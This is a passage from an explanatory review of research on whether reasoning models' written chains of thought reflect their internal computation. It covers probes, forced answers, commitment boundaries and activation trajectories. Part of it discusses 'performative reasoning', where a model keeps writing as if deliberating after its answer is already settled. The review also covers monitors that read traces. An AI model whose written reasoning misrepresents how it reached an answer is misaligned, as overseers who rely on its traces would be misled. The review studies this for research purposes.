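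In a second game, researchers told models to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o finished 13.5% of its games without a contradiction. That share rose only to 21% when the researchers reminded GPT-4o at every step which object it had chosen, and to 27.5% when they also gave it the correct order of the objects by size, weight and other properties. Most of the contradictions must therefore have had a cause other than forgetting the object.

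The third test was a number trick. The model thinks of four numbers, repeats the list to get eight, and rearranges it. It sets the first number aside and removes others until one remains, which always equals the number it set aside. Without written reasoning, nine of the eleven models that gave usable answers succeeded in less than 6% of trials, and the best succeeded in 26%, even though a model could pass by answering "7" when asked for each of the two numbers. With written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in all 150 trials and o3-mini in 145, but o4-mini in only 54. The successful models could keep the numbers in their traces, so the failures without written reasoning came more from having nowhere to store an arbitrary choice than from the operations.

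### How long a value lasts

An ordinary model can compute a value before writing it. In the equation puzzles, the value could be reliably read from the activations for only a few tokens before it appeared in the text, and later steps then used the written digit whenever they needed it. CODI's network kept one or two results in its activations over several positions, but its training had given it a channel for doing so. When an ordinary model makes an arbitrary choice, the text is the only lasting record of it.

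The limits on values that a model can compute from the question are less certain. The probing and patching experiments used models with at most 34 billion parameters, none of which were trained to write long chains of thought. Claude Mythos 5.2 improved at solving problems without written reasoning, which suggests that newer models can complete more steps before they need to write one down.

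## Does the model settle on its answer before the text does?

A model that keeps few intermediate results in its activations could still have its final answer long before it writes one. If it can recall the answer, it needs no intermediate steps, and a trace that weighs the options may not affect the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) use the term "performative reasoning" for cases where a model is already strongly confident in its final answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. Goodfire, the company where most of these researchers work, adds in its web summary of the paper that the term describes this mismatch and does not accuse models of deception.

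### Three ways to read an answer early

Boppana and colleagues tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B, on four-option questions from two benchmarks. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 harder questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The researchers cut each reasoning trace at many points and tried to predict which letter the model would eventually choose, whether right or wrong.

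One prediction came from an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give the activation at each position so far and predicts the answer from the weighted mix. To get another, the forced answer, the researchers closed the reasoning section early, began the answer for the model and read off the probabilities of the four letters. The last came from a monitor, another language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) that read the question and the trace so far. The researchers told it to infer which answer the model was heading toward without solving the question, and to reply "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign.

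On MMLU-Redux, the best attention probe for DeepSeek-R1 predicted the final answer with 87.98% accuracy, averaged over all positions in each trace. A linear probe that read one token at a time reached 31.85%, close to chance. So the answer seems to be easy to read only at certain positions, which a probe has to find, as the model's own attention can.

An attention probe trained on random labels scored 28.24%. Boppana and colleagues take this as a sign that the real probe reads out information instead of computing the answer itself. This control is weak evidence for that, because no probe could learn to predict real answers from random labels, however much computation it did. The monitor isn't a text-only baseline either, because it was told not to solve the question. A better reason to trust the result is that a small probe has no knowledge of history or law. If it predicts the answer to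 a new question before the trace has discussed the options, DeepSeek-R1 has presumably retrieved something that points to that answer.

### Easy and hard questions

On MMLU-Redux, probes and forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace, and the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. Some probes beat chance even before the reasoning began. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started much lower and improved gradually. To measure this contrast, the table compares how fast each method's accuracy rose along the trace, using the average difference in slope between the monitor's curve and each of the others.

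| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A value near zero means the answer became clearer in the text about as fast as it did in the model. DeepSeek-R1's results fit the paper's conclusion that harder questions bring out genuine reasoning, but GPT-OSS's score on the hard questions was still about half its score on the easy ones. The measure would also miss a case where the model's internal state contained the answer from the first token but the text never revealed it, because both curves would be flat and the difference would be zero.

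The probes were trained only on MMLU-Redux. On GPQA-Diamond, they were right 68% of the time for DeepSeek-R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS, so they could be missing some early answers because they transfer poorly. But forcing the models to answer requires no training, and it shows the same contrast.

Two DeepSeek-R1 traces illustrate the difference. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through the four options three times, but the probe assigned more than 90% probability to the same option throughout. On a question about the output of a line of Python 3 code, the probe at first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 the model began discussing the differences between the two versions, and the probe's prediction and the text both changed.

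In smaller models, probes were less able to detect the final answer before the text gave it. The best probe averaged 55% accuracy on MMLU-Redux for a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters and 73% for one with 32 billion. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the same questions are harder for smaller models, which can answer fewer of them without reasoning first. However, the smaller models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, so they differ from it in training as well as size.

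### Turning points and early exits

The monitor also marked turning points in each trace, where the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. These traces had 0.020 turning points per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096.

The paper's abstract says that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's belief, but the counts show only that they are about twice as common in less confident responses. Goodfire makes this weaker claim and stresses that individual turning points don't reliably coincide with shifts in confidence. DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered twice as often in the ten steps after a 20-point shift as in stretches without one, but only on MMLU-Redux. For GPT-OSS, turning points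 sometimes came before the shifts, and the pattern changed with the size of the window. Confident responses may also just be responses to easier questions. The comparison therefore doesn't establish what a particular "Wait" indicates about the model's state when it writes the word.

If the answer is available early, a system could stop the trace and use the probe's prediction. The paper's abstract reports savings of up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond. Its main text gives savings of 68% and 50% for DeepSeek-R1, with 97% of the original accuracy on each benchmark, but the system stopped at 95% confidence on MMLU-Redux and 80% on GPQA-Diamond. Goodfire's summary uses the 95% threshold for both and gives savings of 67.7% on MMLU-Redux and 33.4% on GPQA-Diamond, with 96.7% and 100.8% of the original accuracy.

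### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used forced answers to look for the sentence at which a model's answer becomes stable. They call the text after that sentence epiphenomenal reasoning, meaning that it leaves the probability of the final answer almost unchanged. This category is broader than performative reasoning because it includes any checking a model does after openly stating its answer.

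Let Xᵢ be the question, the first i sentences of the trace, a marker that ends the reasoning, and a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is". The step confidence is the highest probability that the model gives to any answer at that point:

pᵢ = maxₐ P(a | Xᵢ).

In practice, it is the probability of the answer's first token. The commitment boundary i\* is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence:

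i\* = arg maxᵢ (pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁).

A forced answer counts as a guess if the model's confidence pᵢ exceeds τ = p₀ + ½(pₙ − p₀), the midpoint between its confidence without a trace (p₀) and after the full trace (pₙ). A guess is a final guess if it matches the answer after the full trace, and a mid-guess otherwise.

Here is an invented trace for the puzzle "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2; A = ?", with invented confidences.

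| i | Sentence | Forced answer | pᵢ | Rise | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no trace) | 4 | 0.20 | | No guess |
| 1 | "C = 1 + 2 = 3." | 5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | No guess |
| 2 | "So B = 2 + 3 = 6." | 7 | 0.62 | 0.22 | Mid-guess |
| 3 | "Wait, 2 + 3 = 5, so B = 5." | 6 | 0.95 | 0.33 | Final guess |
| 4 | "Then A = 1 + 5 = 6." | 6 | 0.97 | 0.02 | Final guess |
| 5 | "Let me check that again." | 6 | 0.96 | −0.01 | Final guess |
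| 6 | "Yes, A = 6." | 6 | 0.98 | 0.02 | Final guess |

The threshold is 0.20 + ½(0.98 − 0.20) = 0.59, so the 7 counts as a mid-guess. Confidence rises most at sentence 3, which puts the boundary halfway through the trace. If the model had been 80% confident in the 7, the largest rise would have come at sentence 2, when the forced answer was still wrong. In the paper's appendix, pᵢ is instead the probability of the final answer's first token, which would avoid this problem.

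Scalena and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B on two mathematics benchmarks, a set of logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. They excluded traces for questions the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and traces that raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. They also excluded traces in which a different forced answer began with the same token as the final answer, as 420 and 49 might. This rule removed about 9% of traces overall but 57% of gemma's on AIME 2025.

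In the remaining traces, confidence tended to jump. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary, where the answer stabilised, came after 13% to 23% of the tokens for gemma, depending on the benchmark, and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. Up to 87% of gemma's reasoning therefore came after the boundary.

These positions don't show that the model settled on its answer before the text stated it, because the researchers didn't compare the boundary with the place where the trace first states the answer. Much of the text after the boundary may check an answer the trace has already stated. *First Try Matters* (2025) measured the text that follows the first candidate answer in traces from eight models. This text took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the benchmark, and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

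### Changing the numbers on either side

To test the two sides of the boundary, Scalena and colleagues raised or lowered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME 2025 traces by 1 to 5, then forced the model to answer. In one condition, they kept only the part of each trace up to the boundary and changed numbers there. In the other, they kept the whole trace and changed numbers only after the boundary.

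| Share of numbers changed | Answer unchanged, edits before the boundary (%) | Answer unchanged, edits after the boundary (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61 | 95 |
| 50% | 27 | 72 |

The results show that the answer depends on numbers in the earlier text, as the store account predicts. But the comparison is uneven, because the model still had the whole earlier solution when the edits came after the boundary, and had only the edited text when they came before it. A fairer test would change the early numbers and keep the rest of the trace. The later text also affects the answer, since changing half of its numbers altered the answer in 28% of runs.

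In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) corrupted the last third of worked solutions given to a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy fell by 76 points when the solutions ended with a line such as "The answer is 24", but by only 4 points when that line was removed and the reasoning left in place. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters usually followed a wrong closing line even when every step before it was right, whereas one with 32 billion almost never did. In any test of this kind, then, an edit may change the model's answer simply because it changes a written answer that the model copies, wherever the computation took place.

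Scalena and colleagues found that sentences with a word such as "wait", "but" or "check" among their first three words were about as common before the answer stabilised as after. For example, about 12% of Qwen3-14B's sentences began with "but" both before and after. This is consistent with the turning-point counts of Boppana and colleagues, who compared whole responses. A model could hedge more on questions that are difficult for it and still hedge evenly throughout each trace.

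### Does difficulty or model family matter more?

Boppana and colleagues conclude that performative reasoning depends on how hard the question is for the model. Scalena and colleagues say that model family has a stronger effect on where the boundary falls. The two groups used different questions and different measures, so both conclusions could be right.

Scalena and colleagues dropped questions that a model could answer immediately, which are the questions where Boppana and colleagues found the clearest performative reasoning. Dropping them narrows the range of difficulty and makes differences between models stand out more. Boppana and colleagues also found differences between models, with GPT-OSS having a much larger gap than DeepSeek-R1 on the same hard questions.

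The position of the boundary also depends on both how much text the model needs to reach its answer and how much it writes afterwards. Suppose two models each reach an answer after 300 tokens, but one then writes 300 more and the other 1,700 more. Their boundaries fall at 50% and 15%. If a harder question takes both models 1,200 tokens to answer and each writes as much afterwards as before, the boundaries move to 80% and 41%. Difficulty affects how much text a model needs to reach its answer, while the amount it writes afterwards may depend largely on how developers trained it to check its work. *First Try Matters* found that the two quantities interact, because models checked their work more on easier problems than on hard ones.

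### Knowing that an answer will be right

A model could also represent whether its answer will be correct before it has that answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for this in six reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*. They split each trace at phrases such as "wait" and "double-check", so that each segment ended with an intermediate answer, and trained a probe to predict whether that answer was correct. For a distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.84 on the MATH benchmark and 0.67 on logic puzzles. A probe trained on simpler mathematics problems scored only 0.56 on the logic puzzles.

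For the same model on MATH, the researchers then tried to predict whether a segment's answer would be correct before the segment reached it. Accuracy peaked at 79% and was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through a segment, 10 points lower halfway and 5 points lower just before the end. About 77% of the intermediate answers were correct, so a probe that always predicted "correct" would have scored about as well as the best result. Later segments often recheck an answer that the trace has already given, so a prediction made before a segment's answer isn't always made before that answer first appears in the text. The researchers also had no text-only baseline and didn't control for question difficulty.

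*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compared a probe with a word-frequency classifier as a text baseline. From the first step alone, the probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.787, while the classifier reached 0.590. This gap may overstate how much information is missing from the text, because Kirin found that such classifiers can miss much of what a fine-tuned model picks up from the same words.

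A method that predicts failure well may still not locate the mistake. Subhnil and Belkhiter (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. None of their individual probes located the failing step more accurately than a rule based only on the length of the trace.

Zhang and colleagues also used their probe to stop traces early. With a threshold of 0.85, the Llama model wrote 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. They conclude that the model has information about correctness but fails to use it efficiently. This result shows that an outside system can use the information, but not whether the model does.

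### How far ahead the model plans

Recall questions need few steps, so an early answer to one is weak evidence of planning. Xu, Yu and colleagues compared 12 tasks in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026). They used Tele-Lens, a probe that transforms a single activation and passes it to the model's output layer. They applied it to Qwen3-32B and to a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning.

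One task, Parity, asks whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The model's trace counts through the sequence, and Xu and colleagues measured the probability the probe assigned to the correct answer after each of the last four digits. For the smaller model it was 0.49, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.97. The whole sequence was in the question, so only the difficulty of the computation prevented the model from working out the answer earlier. It evidently did so only when the written count was complete. Both models also performed close to chance when they had to answer without a trace, so the probe probably hadn't missed an answer they already had.

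On MMLU and a set of common-sense questions, by contrast, the probe could partly read the final answer within the first few tokens. It was less accurate at that point than the model's own direct answers, and Xu and colleagues conclude that it detects a vague "gist" rather than the result of a plan. This conclusion is less certain than the one about Parity because Tele-Lens reads one position at a time. On a similar set of questions, Boppana and colleagues' single-token probe did little better than chance while their attention probe succeeded, so Tele-Lens may underestimate how much information about the answer is available in the model.

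The probes also predicted the coming text only a short way ahead. For the smaller model, the probe's top five predictions included the true token more than half the time for the next two positions, but accuracy was lower for later positions. Early activations predicted trace length well on Parity, where it depends on the length of the question. They predicted it poorly on a graph path task, where the model would have had to work out the path to know the trace's length.

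Xu and colleagues used the early signal to decide when Qwen3-32B could skip its trace. At a cautious threshold, the model skipped 16.2% of traces on the common-sense questions, 12.4% on MMLU and none on Parity, and average accuracy across all 12 tasks fell by 0.03 points. The early answers are good enough to use without a trace on some recall questions, but they are not evidence that a model has worked through a long computation in advance.

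### What does a forced answer reveal?

In the invented trace, the forced answer is already 6 after sentence 3, although the trace doesn't calculate A until sentence 4. The model might have computed 6 while writing sentence 3, or it might have added 1 and 5 only when asked for an answer. Forcing an answer runs the model at least once more with a prompt that asks for a result, and one run is enough for a short sum. In that case, sentence 4 would be labeled "epiphenomenal" only because forcing the answer made the model do the same calculation.

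A forced answer can also be a partial result. In one example from Scalena and colleagues, gemma gave 21 when forced to answer, but its final answer was 70, which it wrote as 21 + 56 − 7. The model may never have settled on 21 and may just have supplied the most relevant number so far. If so, some forced answers are steps in a calculation, not hypotheses that the model later rejects. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the forcing phrase pushes the model to commit when it might have continued to deliberate.

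Forcing an answer can also hide one that is already available. In Boppana and colleagues' distilled models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the trace, while the probes remained accurate. The researchers suggest that an abrupt interruption leads the model to produce an answer that is plausible given its current sentence. *CRoS* (2026) points out that cutting a trace also removes information. When training rewarded models for answers that changed after a cut, the models learned to write traces of about 350 tokens or fewer, compared with 1,890 under ordinary rewards, and included less useful information in them.

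The results also depend on how commitment is defined. *Drop the Act* (2026) places it at the first step where the forced answer is correct and calls every later step performative. But the first correct answer can be luck. A model that guessed at random among four options, independently at each of ten steps, would be right at least once with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. Real forced answers aren't independent, but any wavering between options also makes an early lucky match more likely. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) avoids some of this confusion by recording separately whether a forced answer is correct and whether it matches the model's final answer.

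Another team, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, required the preference to be stable. At each token they compared the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts on a yes-or-no question:

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no).

The model counts as committed from the first token at which δ favours its eventual answer by at least 2 (88% confidence), provided the preference never reverses before the answer appears. In Qwen3-4B's short, structured responses, commitment came on average 17 to 31 tokens before the written verdict. The model also committed early to wrong answers, so a stable preference did not mean the answer was correct. The researchers say that δ depends on the wording of the verdicts they supplied and does not measure belief in general. Steering the activations shifted δ slightly but rarely changed the written answer.

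A forced answer is best understood as what the model can produce from its current position with a little more computation. On recall questions, it is close to an answer the model already holds, especially when an attention probe finds the same answer without forcing. On calculation questions, it may only show that little work remains.

### What text after commitment could do

Text that leaves the forced answer unchanged can still affect the model's confidence in it. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared forced answers with freely reasoned ones on questions about future events. The forced answer matched the model's most common free answer on 67% of the questions. In about two-thirds of cases, the reasoning mainly concentrated probability on the option already ahead. Free reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 points on questions like those used in training, and by less on others.

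Small gains of this kind could justify a lot of checking. Suppose a model checks 100 answers and corrects three of them. It may be unable to predict which three need checking, so a reward for correct answers would favour checking them all, unless the reward also penalised each token. Goodfire makes a similar point, that it may be rational for a model to continue when only accuracy counts. Scalena and colleagues found that stopping traces early lowered accuracy. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b kept 89% of its full accuracy and saved 39% of the tokens when it stopped at the first sign of a final guess. When it waited for five consecutive signs, it kept 98% of its accuracy but saved only 26% of the tokens.

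Later text might also improve a model's estimate of how likely it is to be right. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that models' stated confidence matched their accuracy better as the trace went on. By contrast, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that longer reasoning made models more overconfident when judging how confident experts are in statements about climate and health. Letting the models search for evidence helped far more. Extra text may improve calibration only when the model can check something by reasoning about it. In either case, a forced answer would show the change in confidence only if the model's preferred option also changed.

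## Does the path of the activations follow the logic or the wording?

Forced answers and most probes examine a trace one position at a time. Some researchers instead study its trajectory, the sequence of activations at successive tokens, sentences or steps, because the trajectory's shape might show how a model reasons and not just what it has concluded. But the model computes every activation from the text so far, so wording affects the trajectory too. Arguments with the same logic also tend to share connectives, step numbers and length, which makes it hard to separate the effect of logic from the effect of wording.

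### Measuring a path

As a vector, an activation marks a point in a space of many dimensions. The position of step t is that point, yₜ. The velocity is the change from one step to the next:

vₜ = yₜ₊₁ − yₜ.

The Menger curvature of three successive points is 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle that passes through all of them. If θ is the angle between the two velocities, this equals

c = 2√(1 − cos²θ) / ‖yₜ₊₁ − yₜ₋₁‖,

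where the double bars stand for length. A straight path has zero curvature. Directness compares the whole path with a straight line:

D = (distance from the first point to the last) / (total length of the path).

It is 1 for a straight path and close to 0 for one that wanders or returns to its start.

Suppose a path in two dimensions runs through (0, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 4). Its velocities are (3, 0) and (0, 4), which are at right angles, so cos θ is 0. The first and last points are 5 apart, so the curvature is 2/5 = 0.4. The path is 7 units long, so its directness is 5/7, or about 0.71.

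Adding (10, 10) to every point changes all the positions but leaves the velocities, the curvature and the directness the same. Likewise, if writing in German rather than English added one fixed vector to every activation, it would change only the positions. So when the influence of language or topic drops as researchers move from position to velocity, this is partly because subtracting each position from the next cancels any fixed shift. The drop doesn't show that what remains is logic.

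### One argument in twenty topics

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, tried to separate logic from subject matter. They had GPT-5 write 30 logical skeletons in symbols, each 8 to 16 steps long, then rewrite each one for 20 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. For example, the step "A → B" became a rule about moisture and thunderclouds in a weather text and one about a firm's ability to pay interest in a finance text.

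The researchers then ran these texts through language models and averaged the final-layer activations over each step's tokens to get that step's position. They compared positions and velocities by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They compared curvatures by correlation. The table gives the results for Qwen3 0.6B.

| Measure | Same logic | Same topic | Same language | Same logic, steps shuffled |
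|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Velocity | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Curvature | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

The position of the activations mostly follows the language of the text, and the curvature of their path mostly follows the logical skeleton. In five other models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the curvature similarity between texts with the same logic was between 0.46 and 0.58. Zhou and colleagues conclude that language models internalise logic beyond surface form, and suggest that a general, possibly universal, law explains the agreement between models. But all the models read the same texts, so a pattern in the wording would also have produced similar results in each.

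The versions shared such a pattern, and GPT-5 was instructed to keep the number, order and bracketed labels of the steps. In the published example, the weather and finance versions both state their rules as "If …, then …". The third step begins "For any location x" in the weather version and "For any security x" in the finance version. In both, the sixth step cites steps [1] and [5] and largely repeats the second half of the first step. The German versions use "Wenn …, dann …" with the same bracketed numbers, and the short factual steps come in the same places.

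Counting words would be enough to produce similar curvatures. Suppose a text states a rule, then a fact, then a conclusion, and a researcher plots each step by how many times it contains "if" and how many earlier steps it cites. The three points are (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 2), and the curvature is 2/√5, or about 0.89. Texts with this structure would have the same path whatever their topic, although the counts involve no inference.

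The shuffled baseline doesn't rule this out. When the model read the steps in random order, the similarity in curvature disappeared. But if each text had its own random order, the shared phrases no longer appeared at the same steps across texts either. Shuffling every version of a skeleton in the same way would be more informative, because it would break the argument but keep the phrases aligned. Another test would change only the validity of a step, for instance by concluding from [1] and [5] that temperatures drop rather than that thunderclouds develop.

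The models also read finished arguments rather than writing their own. Zhou and colleagues say that their theory covers understanding, not generation, and that they therefore can't relate curvature to the accuracy of a model's answers. Their theory describes reasoning as a smooth flow, with logic controlling its velocity. But a smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points, and they accept that no experiment could rigorously verify smoothness. The experiments show that activations reflect what kinds of steps a text contains and in what order, but a model could pick up this pattern from the phrasing alone.

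### Detecting the step number

In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied solutions written by three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, an instruction-tuned version and one distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They prompted each model to label its steps "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on, and to put a marker before its final answer. They then took the activation at the token just before each label and, for each step number, trained a linear probe to distinguish that step from all the others.

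The probe for Step 1 was more than 99% accurate at every layer, and the probe for Step 2 reached that level by layer 2. Probes for later steps became accurate only at deeper layers. The probe for Step 5 was 58% to 77% accurate at layer 0, depending on the version of the model, and passed 90% only after layer 6. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model tracks where it is in its reasoning.

Near-perfect detection at layer 0 suggests a simpler explanation for the early steps. If "layer 0" means the embedding, the vector depends only on the token, because Llama models bring in position only through attention. If it means the first transformer layer, the model has applied attention to the earlier text only once. In either case, little reasoning about the problem could have happened by that point. Step 1 is also a special case because the token before it comes at or near the end of the prompt,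 which closes with the same words for every question, while the other labels follow a sentence of the solution.

The greater depth that later steps require is more interesting, but the model has to work out which step number to write next in any case. After "Step 4:" it can get the 5 by attending to the previous label. A state that holds this number and helps to write the next label would be internal, but it would be a count of the text's parts and need not represent how much of the problem the model has solved.

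To test whether the result depended on the "Step" labels, the researchers removed the formatting instructions. The instruction-tuned model still wrote these labels in 64.5% of its responses. In the rest, the researchers applied the original probes, without retraining, to activations at the ends of paragraphs, lines, sentences or list items. At the best layer, accuracy was about 84% or higher for every step, compared with an average of 59% for probes trained on shuffled training labels.

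This suggests that the probes respond to more than the word "Step", but the accuracy figures are hard to interpret. The responses without labels averaged more than six segments plus an answer, and each step number occurs at most once in a response. If the test data kept this natural mix, a probe that always answered "no" would have been right more than 80% of the time. The shuffled probes don't show this baseline, because the training gave the rare "yes" examples and the common "no" examples equal total weight, which discourages always answering "no". AUROC would have been a better measure. Even a clear success could mean only that the model tracks how many paragraphs it has written.

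### Right and wrong solutions

The same study compared the paths of correct and incorrect solutions to GSM8K problems. The average distance between the activations before Step 1 and Step 2 was 170 in both groups. The paths differed at the end, where the average distance from the last step to the answer marker was 115 for correct solutions and 102 for incorrect ones. Classifiers that used the late part of the path predicted correctness with an AUROC of up to 0.87 and an average of 0.83 across layers, while those that used early steps averaged about 0.63.

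Sun and colleagues describe this as prediction in the middle of reasoning, but the late features include the activation just before the answer marker. By then the model has written every step, so any wrong sum or missing step is already visible in the text. The classifier that used the path reached 0.852, averaged over three random seeds, compared with 0.649 for one given only the number of steps and 0.765 for one that used features of the model's developing word predictions. Balancing the data for length hardly changed the result. The researchers did not try a text-only baseline.

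They also argue that correctness depends on how the model reached its final state and not only on the state itself. Their averages over the three seeds don't support this. The final activation alone gave 0.859, and adding the last movement of the path gave 0.853.

The format of the solutions made a large difference. When the same model answered GSM8K questions in a free format, the predictor's AUROC fell to 0.60. On the harder MATH-500 problems, it fell only to 0.73. A predictor of faulty reasoning should not lose most of its power when the layout changes, so this one had probably learned a good deal about the required one. It was still somewhat useful. When the researchers inserted an extra "Step" label only in solutions that the predictor flagged, the model corrected 26 of 90 wrong solutions but made 14 correct ones wrong.

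### Why longer paths look less direct

Length affects trajectories even more strongly than these comparisons suggest. Each new token makes the path longer but may not take it further from its start. In a space of many dimensions, a path of 100 random steps, each one unit long, ends about √100 = 10 units from its start, so its directness (that distance divided by the path's length) is about 0.10. After 400 steps it is about 20 units away, and its directness has fallen to 0.05. Directness falls even faster if the path can't leave a limited region, because the distance from the start stops growing.

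Models write more on hard problems, so their activations' paths will look less direct on those problems even if nothing else changes. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) tried to remove this effect in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families on 500 problems each in competitive programming, mathematics and satisfiability, which asks whether any assignment of true and false can satisfy a set of logical conditions. They recorded activations every ten tokens at five layers.

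To measure difficulty, they used the results of 32 models and assumed that model j solves problem i with probability

σ(θⱼ − bᵢ),

where θⱼ is the ability of the model, bᵢ is the difficulty of the problem, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. They then fitted a line for each model and layer,

D = β₀ + β₁ log N + ε,

where N is the number of tokens in the part of the response they analysed. The remainder, ε, shows whether a path is more or less direct than the line predicts for its length. The last step was to correlate ε with difficulty.

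For reasoning models on programming problems, this correction changed the median correlation between difficulty and directness from −0.73 to +0.41. Harder problems had less direct paths before the correction but more direct paths than expected after it. The sign also reversed in the other two domains, but the reasoning models differed less from their baselines there.

| Problems | Reasoning models, after correction | Baselines, after correction |
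|---|---|---|
| Programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

The satisfiability results show that a model can produce the positive correlation without reasoning training. Only the programming results clearly support the claim in the paper's title.

The correction itself can create a pattern if the line has the wrong shape. Suppose that length alone determines directness, with D = 20/N, and a researcher fits the straight line in log N to five invented traces:

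| Tokens | Directness | Value on fitted line | Corrected directness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0400 | 0.0335 | +0.0065 |
| 1,000 | 0.0200 | 0.0245 | −0.0045 |
| 2,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0155 | −0.0055 |
| 4,000 | 0.0050 | 0.0065 | −0.0015 |
| 8,000 | 0.0025 | −0.0025 | +0.0050 |

From 2,000 tokens upwards, the corrected directness rises with length even though the model is doing nothing different. If the hardest problems produce the longest traces, their paths will seem unusually direct.

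Gjølbye and colleagues found little remaining correlation between length and corrected directness on the programming problems, but a correlation can miss a U-shaped pattern like this one. They also tried three other corrections. One based on 1/√N agreed closely with the original (rank correlation 0.96). A correction that took logarithms of both quantities, which would be exact in the invented case, showed no agreement (−0.003), and comparing traces within bands of similar length gave a negative correlation (−0.62). They report that the gap between reasoning models and baselines on programming appears under all four methods, though its size varies. The existence of the gap is therefore better supported than the figure of +0.41.

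The reasoning models and the baselines also produced different kinds of text. For reasoning models, the path covered the marked thinking section. For baselines on programming problems, it covered the text before the first block of code, which was typically the first 38% of the response for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. On mathematics problems, it covered the text before the final answer, typically 98% of the response for the 7-billion-parameter version. The largest gap therefore appeared where the researchers compared a long search for a solution with a short introduction to a program. Using the baselines' whole responses changed their correlations by 0.09 on average and 0.22 at most, so the choice of cutoff does not explain the gap. However, the texts still differed in subject matter and style, and a trace that starts by restating a problem and ends by planning a program may cover more distance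 simply because its vocabulary changes.

On programming problems, linear probes predicted difficulty from the prompt about equally well in both kinds of model, so the gap probably isn't due to reasoning models recognising hard problems more clearly. In the four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the link between difficulty and directness went together with more sentences that changed strategy or expressed uncertainty, as judged by other language models. Because these sentences are part of the text that produces the path, Gjølbye and colleagues call their result an association and not a mechanism.

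### Regimes in a trace

A path might also pass through distinct phases, with different rules of movement in each. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, looked for such phases with a switching dynamical system. They took the activation at the end of each sentence and compressed it into a smaller vector, zₜ, with an encoder that learns to place neighbouring sentences close together. The model of the path assumes that each sentence belongs to one of K hidden regimes, sₜ. The chance of moving from regime i to regime j is

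P(sₜ₊₁ = j | sₜ = i) = Tᵢⱼ,

and when the current regime is k, the vector changes according to

zₜ₊₁ = Aₖzₜ + bₖ + εₜ,

where the matrix Aₖ and the vector bₖ belong to that regime and εₜ is random noise.

If z were a single number instead of a vector, regime 1 might follow the rule z → 0.5z + 1, which moves z towards 2, and regime 2 the rule z → 0.5z − 1, which moves it towards −2. Starting from 0, three steps in regime 1 give 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and two steps in regime 2 then give −0.125 and about −1.06. Someone who saw only these numbers could infer a switch after 1.75. The fitting procedure does the same in more dimensions, alternating between estimating each sentence's regime and re-estimating the rules.

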